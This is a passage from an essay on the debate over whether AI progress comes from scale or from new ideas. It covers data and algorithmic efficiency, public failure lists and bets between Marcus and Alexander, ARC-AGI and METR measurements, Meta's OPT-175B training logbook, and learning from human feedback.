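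Beren Millidge had reached a similar conclusion about data a year earlier by looking at how laboratories were spending their money and effort. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as mainly a period of enlarging models and datasets. It also suggests that algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning, the Muon optimiser and a more efficient form of attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because of data, since pretrained models had become good enough to earn some rewards from the start.

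Data fits poorly into either slogan. Amodei and de Freitas both listed it among the things to scale, but building a classifier that picks out good web pages is fairly specialised research. It also requires people to decide what a model should learn, and Brooks said human knowledge would enter through such decisions.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing?

Forethought used the LSTM result to ask how fast methods would improve without larger training runs. Forethought calculated from the original version of the paper that, at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 155 instead of 21,400. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Most of the 155 comes from the single switch to transformers, so anyone who started counting after 2017 would find much slower progress. (The paper itself gives a gain of only 20 at this scale. That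 is hard to reconcile with the 26 it measured with about a thirtieth of the compute.)

This affects proposals to limit dangerous AI. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations and also restrict research, because its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. If most of that fall depended on growing compute budgets, a cap would stay effective for longer than they feared, and there would be less need to restrict research. Letting compute grow while holding back new algorithms looks harder. If transformers had been held back, by 2026 even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would have noticed the advantage.

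The evidence supports predictions about future progress less strongly, as Forethought admits. Slow progress at fixed compute in the past is some reason to expect slow progress to continue. But if each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, the past is a poor guide, and researchers with much larger machines might find ideas that are useless on present ones. The same evidence could therefore make a rapid burst of progress from software alone seem either less or more likely.

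Some economists have built this dependence on compute into their models. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by the amount of compute, so automated researchers who kept improving the algorithms could raise AI's abilities without limit on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then help little until more chips were available. The truth presumably lies between the two. In the LSTM experiment, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, but it was already 6 times better on the smallest budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show that compute sets a ceiling on the gains from better algorithms.

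Two serious objections remain. First, Forethought's calculation concerns pretraining loss, while much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning. The gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, but nobody has measured how they vary with compute. Second, Ho writes in the Epoch AI article that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if better algorithms help only as compute grows, and Ho thinks better data is a more natural explanation.

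### Hooker's case against size

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing from the progress of small models in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that bigger is not always better. Her earlier paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), described this question as a decades-old debate. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her evidence. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of entries on a public leaderboard and found that such cases formed a systematic trend. She notes that scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its abilities.

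Her examples refute the crude belief that a model with more parameters must be better, but they show much less about compute. A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens uses about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1.5 times as many as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Developers have moved compute from model size to longer training, as the Chinchilla results encouraged them to do, and parameter counts don't reflect this shift.

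The comparisons also set new small models against old large ones. They show that methods and data improved, which few advocates of scale deny. To show that scale is dying, Hooker would need evidence that new large models are hardly better than new small ones made with the same methods. The LSTM experiment suggests the opposite, since the better architecture helped more when the compute budget was larger. If that holds for newer methods, the improvements that let a new small model beat an old large one will help a new large model at least as much.

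Small models often owe part of their ability to large ones, too. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT's abilities for about 3 percent of its training compute. Leaving out the compute used to train BERT is what makes this look like a gain of more than 30 times.

Hooker's argument about access is stronger. Within a few years, a small team can match results that once required a giant company, which weakens any rule or business plan that treats size as a reliable sign of ability. This doesn't mean the small team can match what the giant company is doing now.

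### The falling price of the same performance

The falling cost of using AI shows how quickly that catching up can happen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

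How fast prices fall depends on the task and on timing. Prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics and 7 to 10 a year on puzzles based on games. They fell by a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reached a given score, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls by a factor of 24.5 on one mathematics test and 3.23 on another.

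This does not measure better algorithms alone, because prices also depend on other things. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one able to reach a certain score, and that competition then removes the premium. One of their readers pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some prices may be below cost. A cheap model trained on questions similar to those in a test can also match an expensive model's score without being as useful.

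Hardware accounts for a small part of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI was falling six times faster than the price of compute. If they compared the two on a logarithmic scale, compute became about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves a factor of more than 8 for everything else. No other reading also makes sense of their figures for batteries and electricity.

Some of what remains comes from using more compute. A developer can train a small model for much longer than under Chinchilla's rule, or train it on a huge model's outputs. Either approach lets the developer charge less per answer but raises the total spent on training. The 13-fold figure is therefore good evidence that abilities spread quickly once somebody has paid to reach them, but it can't be compared directly with estimates of how fast training methods improve.

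## Failure lists, benchmarks and bets as tests

Both camps also argued from public tests, because neither a falling loss nor a falling price shows whether a model can reason. Sceptics published questions that models had got wrong, other people tried the questions again on newer models, and a few bet on the outcome. Such a test is most useful when somebody has said in advance what would count as success and who would decide, but few of the famous ones met that standard.

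### Marcus's lists of failures

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. When he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, the model gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a similar set for GPT-3. In one story, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 added, "You are now dead."

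Marcus and Davis recorded 157 prompts, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. These totals don't show how often GPT-3 fails, because Marcus and Davis first tried their ideas on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any prompt that the game handled well. They kept no record of how many they dropped. They disclosed all this and called the totals "essentially meaningless". A list of 15 failures doesn't show a failure rate either, since testers could collect one from a model that fails every second question or, with a longer search, from one that fails every hundredth. Some of the grading was also debatable. For example, they marked GPT-3 down for having a diner without a spoon ask to share a neighbour's, on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

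The failure lists refute the claim that GPT-3 reliably understood everyday situations, since a few counterexamples are enough for that. They are much weaker evidence that later models would keep failing.

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, put nine of the GPT-2 questions to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded. He also tried a similar example for each, in case OpenAI had patched the published questions, and found no sign that it had. On six of the questions that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version scored four and a half. Wording mattered a good deal. The model failed to locate some keys left in a pub when the prompt was an unfinished story, but located them correctly when he asked a direct question.

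Alexander said the newer model did better because it was bigger. But it was probably InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. His experiment therefore shows that the failures mostly went away within two years, but not that size removed them. He also acknowledged that if people still used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, its makers could fix each mistake that critics pointed out and still have nothing like human intelligence.

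### What a corrected mistake proves

A model can stop making a published mistake because it has gained the general ability, or because the published example or a similar one was in its training data. The model would pass the original prompt in either case, but new examples can distinguish the two explanations if the tester doesn't choose them by looking for failures.

Sceptics' examples often fail that condition. Bowman points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that some researchers build test sets entirely from questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Since people disagree about some answers, a researcher could even build a set on which a careful person scores zero. Such a test can help developers find weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure how able a model is.

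Bowman also objected to judging current systems by old ones. In 2017 two researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could sharply reduce a model's accuracy on questions about it. The best system they studied scored 39 on the hardest version of the test. A 2019 model scored 69, but people kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of a flaw in neural networks in general. Of ten papers that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none analysed a model newer than summer 2019. He didn't deny that companies exaggerate, but he worried that operators who can see a system working will stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't, including when those researchers warn that it does harm.

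In early 2025, Marcus published new errors by ChatGPT, such as a table of American states with rows missing. He had used the free model, GPT-4o, when OpenAI was already selling o1, which listed all 50 states.

The opposite mistake is to make a claim so general that no result could count against it. For example, no number of correct answers could disprove the claim that "language models will always make some errors that no person would make." In June 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to.

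The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked for something more specific, a task at which even a "GPT-10" would do poorly without new ideas. Marcus answered that he would post a video admitting he had been wrong if a model just like GPT-3, only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. The task is clear enough, but the test is nearly impossible to run because no company has built a GPT-10 that is only a bigger GPT-3. Developers kept adding other kinds of training, so even if current models did everything Marcus described, they would not meet his condition.

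### Alexander's bet on pictures

The most famous failure of an image model was DALL-E 2's output for the prompt "red cube on top of a blue cube". OpenAI had reported it in its own paper on the model and suggested that it happened because DALL-E 2 worked from a summary of the caption that didn't clearly record which colour went with which object. If so, the problem was in DALL-E 2's design rather than in image models generally. Alexander had found similar mistakes and wrote that he expected them to disappear with "a few months of future research". Vitor, one of his readers, replied that a real solution would need an internal model of the world and seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

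They bet $100 in June 2022. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
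- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was right in every detail for at least three prompts. Branwen would settle disputes.

Three months later, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using pictures from Google's Imagen, a model that had probably been good enough before the bet was made. Imagen would not generate people, so he used robots instead. Other readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge graded the pictures again. It accepted the cat, but found that the llama's bell looked more like a globe and that the basketball was more orange than red. Both sides of the bet had thought its terms were exact, but Alexander had given the pictures a score of three and Surge gave them one, so he agreed to wait.

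| Date | Model | Scenes right, out of 5 | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander and another blogger |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

The blog post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 the higher score, based on only four pictures per prompt. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) reports that GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try.

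That last detail matters because the terms were generous. A model that draws each scene correctly only one time in ten will get at least one good picture out of ten for about 65 percent of scenes, which is enough to win the bet 77 percent of the time. GPT-4o would have won without this advantage. Vitor noticed soon after agreeing that counting only the best picture made the bet too easy, but he didn't try to back out.

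Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them or on pictures like them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. But GPT-4o correctly drew another of his prompts, a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. That prompt was new and about as hard as the ones in the bet, so memorisation can't easily explain the whole improvement.

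Alexander himself reported that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove the comparison was right. By then the two men agreed about what the model could do, but not about whether its errors on long or strange requests showed that it lacked an ability or had too little of one.

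Marcus made a checkable prediction that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy", but finding half a dozen in under an hour, as he had done, would be a reasonable standard.

### Marcus's tasks for 2029 and 2027

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Other people added to the stake until it reached $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

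| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain the characters, conflicts and motives | Probably close, but there is no agreed test |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met, depending on what "reliably" means |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Not met, and the only task that needs a robot |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Unclear; experienced programmers seldom write that much without a bug |
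| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Probably met or close |

The evidence on proofs is the strongest, since AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of major new theorems by November 2026. Translating any published proof into a form a computer can check is a slightly different task, because the published proof may rely on results that nobody has yet added to the proof checker's library.

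On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows an earlier round of forecasts that gave AI a 96 percent chance of managing more than two of the five tasks before 2030. It also shows 99 percent for novels and 90 percent for proofs. If Musk had accepted, Marcus would probably be on course to lose. Marcus chose the tasks himself as a test of generality, so he could hardly call them unfair. But few people would say that a system that reads novels, formalises proofs and explains films must be as capable as a person, so the list may have been too easy.

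Marcus's next list was harder. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of ten tasks. The new list drops cooking, to avoid depending on robotics, and keeps the earlier tasks involving films, novels, code and proofs. It adds writing accurate obituaries, drafting legal briefs without invented cases, and learning almost any new video game within hours. The other three tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, write Oscar-quality screenplays and make Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

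Brundage will either pay $20,000 to charity or win $2,000 for one, so the bet made sense only if he was at least 91 percent confident. Even if AI does the other seven tasks, he loses unless it also writes a great book or screenplay or makes a great discovery. An earlier Metaculus forecast put his chance of winning at 17 percent. This is consistent with the 96 percent for the 2029 list because the two lists measure very different things. The rapid series of mathematical results in 2026 has probably improved his chances, if the judges count mathematics as science.

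Marcus has done well on shorter deadlines. Musk predicted AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. *2025 in AI predictions* scores Musk's forecast as mostly false. It also records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast was probably right, though again this depends on how strictly one reads "reliably".

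### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They avoid some of these problems because nobody chooses the questions after seeing the answers, but the scoring rule can still produce misleading results.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, but the score rose sharply from 13 billion parameters. Advocates of scaling took such jumps as support for Branwen's idea that a large enough network switches from memorising to understanding.

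Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong, then models that get each digit right 50, 80 and 95 percent of the time will score about 3, 33 and 77 percent. The improvement per digit is steady, but the score appears to jump. (Janus had used the same arithmetic in 2021 to argue that sudden improvement was likely.) When the team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly. More than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

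A jump in correct sums matters to anyone who needs the answers, but it is poor evidence that something new has happened inside the network. The result is also a problem for sceptics, because a score that stays at zero can hide steady progress. Marcus had welcomed BIG-Bench in June 2022 because its 442 authors found that some tasks hardly improved with size, and he said that those tasks were the wall. A few months later, Suzgun and colleagues took 23 tasks on which models had not beaten the average human rater and asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's Codex then beat the average rater on 17. Marcus was right that those tasks needed something besides scale, since the models hadn't grown, but the improvement came from a change to the prompt.

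### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A task on which larger models do worse would be stronger evidence for the sceptics. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest announced in 2022, received 99 proposals for such tasks and gave awards to 11. In one, a model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models did worse because they had memorised the saying better and gave its usual ending.

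On most of the 11 tasks, performance didn't keep falling as models grew. Jason Wei and other researchers at Google tried the same tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they reported that performance still fell with size on only four tasks. On six others, it fell and then rose. They suggested that these six tasks contain an easy distraction as well as the real question, so a small model guesses, a medium-sized one learns to follow the distraction, and a large one learns to ignore it. Giving the model a worked example or asking it to reason in steps improved performance further.

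So a downward trend across several model sizes was a poor predictor of performance at the next size up. But the contest had found real faults in the models that existed then, and four of the downward trends continued even with PaLM. An advocate of scaling who told users in 2022 to wait for a bigger model would have been right about some of these tasks and wrong about others.

### ARC-AGI, from zero to nearly 100 percent

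Chollet's puzzles were the sceptics' best benchmark, because they were easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. GPT-3 solved none of them. Four years later, GPT-4o solved 5 percent. Then o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, solved most of them. The organisers have twice replaced the test with a harder one.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
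| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 76%, or 88% with far more compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63%, or 99.9% with different software |

The scores aren't all comparable. For instance, contest entries run offline on limited hardware, and OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. Even so, the first version of the benchmark lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months.

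ARC-AGI-3 replaces single puzzles with small games that come without stated rules or goals. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a first-time human player takes. A model that solves every level by trying every button therefore scores badly. On this measure, Astra beat the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

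Astra's two scores come from the same model with different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and the game. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it saved. OpenAI's harness also preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role in its headline, because the lower score, from the standard harness, was still eight times the best verified score of two months earlier. The article also notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which is a better reason for caution about the exact numbers.

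Harnesses do make a large difference, though. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent with no change to its parameters. ARC Prize hasn't verified that figure. The team also reran the lowest-scoring games with a higher setting and kept the better result, but the reruns are unlikely to account for most of the 82-point gain. A sceptic can say that explicit programs supplied what was missing, and an advocate can reply that the model wrote those programs.

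The contest results are hard to attribute to size alone. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 73 percent under the contest's strict limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 76 percent on the public leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics card. That result came from many choices about design, training and memory, and Frieder could not identify any one component as decisive.

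### Two measurements from November 2026

Puzzles are very different from ordinary work. The evaluator METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

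These numbers are less precise than they look. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between. These time horizons are also measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept.

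Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR still found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

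Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee on any task. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The sample is small and comes from one research group, but that 17-point difference is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness.

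### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

Vitor's forecast failed because GPT-4o drew the five scenes without being a human-level AI, so the task wasn't AI-complete. Alexander's original forecast also failed. He had expected the problem to take a few months, but by Surge's grading no model had passed after 19 months. Vitor also reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. PaLM, the largest of the well-known language models in 2022, had 540 billion.

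Marcus was right that GPT-4 would still make plenty of reasoning errors, but his opponent agreed with him on that. He also correctly guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't deliver a car in 2022 or 2023 that could drive itself anywhere. The failures he listed for GPT-2 and GPT-3 mostly disappeared, but he had offered them as evidence of an underlying weakness and hadn't predicted that each one would last.

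Alexander gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make "few or no embarrassing errors" in practical reasoning. He suggested beating a ten-year-old as a test. Today's models would very likely pass that test. Whether they make few errors depends on if one counts single answers or demands consistency, and Alexander didn't specify which.

Some of his other forecasts will be hard to settle even after the fact. He gave a 90 percent chance that the first AGI would be a descendant of the deep learning behind GPT-3. Marcus objected that a system that was half language model and half symbolic rules would also be a descendant, so both of them could claim victory. De Freitas's "The Game is Over" and LeCun's "necessary but not sufficient" had no date and no test that either man had agreed to.

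The dispute has also shifted toward investment. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still says that language models are unreliable. He concedes that they are arguably improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. Even if a model passed every test on his 2029 list, that would not show that the investment was justified.

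## How the leading models were built: research, engineering and scale

A test score measures what a model can do, but not how much of that ability came from size and how much from other work. The most detailed public record of that other work comes from Meta, which set out in late 2021 to reproduce GPT-3. Its engineers had a published design to follow and about a thousand graphics chips. The job should have been routine if size and money were all it took to build a large model.

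### Meta's logbook

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes OPT-175B, a transformer with as many parameters as GPT-3 and nearly the same settings. The team copied the settings partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. Even so, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, isolated the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They replaced more than 100 machines, and estimated from that number that the run had also restarted automatically at least 70 times.

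During OPT-175B's training, the loss also sometimes began to climb, and the team had to return to an earlier copy of the model and continue with smaller training steps. They chose the copy using a number called the loss scale. The model's parameters were kept in a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Many training corrections are smaller than that and would become zero, so the software multiplies them by a large factor, the loss scale, and divides by it later. If the multiplied numbers get too big for the format, the software lowers the loss scale. The loss scale tended to crash towards zero when the loss climbed, so the team restarted from copies where it was still at least 1.

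They also changed the training method during the run. A tighter limit on the size of each correction helped. They tried a simpler optimiser, but learning soon stalled and they switched back. An engineering problem had also helped decide which text the model learned from. Before the run, they dropped parts of The Pile, a public collection of text, because those parts tended to destabilise a test model with 1.3 billion parameters.

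Meta published the engineers' full logbook, partly to disclose what Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) calls the "human overhead" of an unstable run. The supercomputing specialist Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, says the logbook is 114 pages long and estimates that training was running for only 52 to 59 percent of the time. At the reported speed, the computation should have taken about 33 days, but the run lasted 56 or 63, depending on the source. The reported speed was a maximum, so the chips may have run more slowly and for more of the time than this estimate suggests.

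The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on most tasks when the prompt contained no examples, and fell somewhat behind when it did.

Larger runs need better engineering just to be as reliable as smaller ones. OPT-175B restarted about once every 13 hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 16,000 of them would stop about every 45 minutes. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about that many newer chips in 2024, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and software handled the recovery in 99 percent of cases. The two teams may have counted failures differently, but Meta had clearly learned a lot about keeping a run going.

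This work produced no new theory of intelligence, so a sceptic like Marcus could fairly say it didn't supply whatever was missing. The work also doesn't fit the idea that anyone with enough chips can build a large model. Some of the compute went into research, and Meta AI noted that experiments can use ten times as many resources as training the final model.

### The people behind GPT-4

OpenAI was more open about its staff than about its model. The credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* include a lead for "uptime and stability" and others for the correctness of the software and the hardware. For pretraining, they divide the work like this:

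| Job | People listed |
|---|---|
| Data | 36 |
| "Training run babysitting" | 24 |
| Optimisation and architecture | 15 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 |

These are counts of names, not hours worked, and many people appear more than once. Seven of the 15 people who worked on optimisation and architecture also helped to watch over the training run. Those seven would be hard to classify under either side of the 2022 ICML debate, which was about whether engineering or science would drive progress.

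GPT-4 was too large for OpenAI to tune by training it repeatedly, so OpenAI used small models to predict how it would perform. They predicted its final loss, and also its success rate on most of the problems in a Python set, the latter using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were good except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

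The same document leaves out the model's size, architecture, hardware, compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gives GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosing the amount of data used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 depended on an important new idea.

### Scale and "schlep"

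Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, called the tedious part of this work "schlep" in *scale schlep and systems*, a 2023 Planned Obsolescence essay she drafted with Kelsey Piper. She uses "scale" to mean training larger models on more data with more compute, and doing so more efficiently. "Schlep" is the work of turning a model into something useful: writing better prompts, collecting special datasets and fine-tuning on them, adding fact-checking steps, connecting the model to tools, and ordinary software engineering.

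Cotra thought scale had been by far the biggest cause of progress up to then. But her definition of scale includes better architectures and training methods, because they get more out of each operation. On a strict reading, even the transformer would count as scale, while human feedback counts as schlep. Her essay has no separate category for new ideas, so it can't show how much they contributed.

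Cotra's clearest example of schlep is ChatGPT. It used the same basic technology as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already made available on a web page full of technical settings. InstructGPT had a small following among researchers, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Cotra attributes the difference to presentation, ease of use and marketing. This is good evidence about what makes a product popular, but a simpler web page doesn't make a model more capable, and the scaling dispute is about capability.

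Other kinds of schlep do improve what a system can do, and Cotra thought they worked better on larger models. Asking a model to reason in steps helped only once the model was large enough. She compared this to a scratchpad, which helps a genius mathematician more than a six-year-old. If she was right, scale and schlep each increase the benefit of the other, much as compute and the transformer did in the LSTM experiments.

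She expected GPT-4.5 to be much better than GPT-4 on most tests, but many people found it disappointing. She also imagined a model that could spend days on one question, writing notes to itself, and by 2026 the leading models worked in a fairly similar way.

### Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 learned to continue web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a question, it might write more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dealt with this in three steps, with the help of 40 contractors:

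1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model answered 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

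The reward model gives each answer a number *r*. The standard formula turns the difference between two numbers into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the rankings. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without more human rankings.

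The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT in 85 percent of comparisons. That fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, which is the fairer comparison. On tasks that required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

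Unlike most successive models, these had the same architecture, so the extra training must explain the difference. The contractors were judging how well the small model met requests from OpenAI's customers, nearly half of which asked it to write something, and it did this better without having become more knowledgeable than the large one. InstructGPT also got worse at several standard tests until the team mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the extra training.

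GPT-4 also got most of its ability from pretraining, and human feedback made the model easier to use. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that human feedback made no difference, on average, to the model's scores on multiple-choice exams. The feedback did make the model much better at avoiding common misconceptions, but worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right.

Ouyang and colleagues used a method that other researchers had developed by 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied to summarising text. They didn't claim to have invented it. The new part was using it for almost any written request, which worked because pretraining had already produced a model that could attempt such requests. Neither slogan fits this new use of an old idea well.

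### Rewards for answers that a program can check

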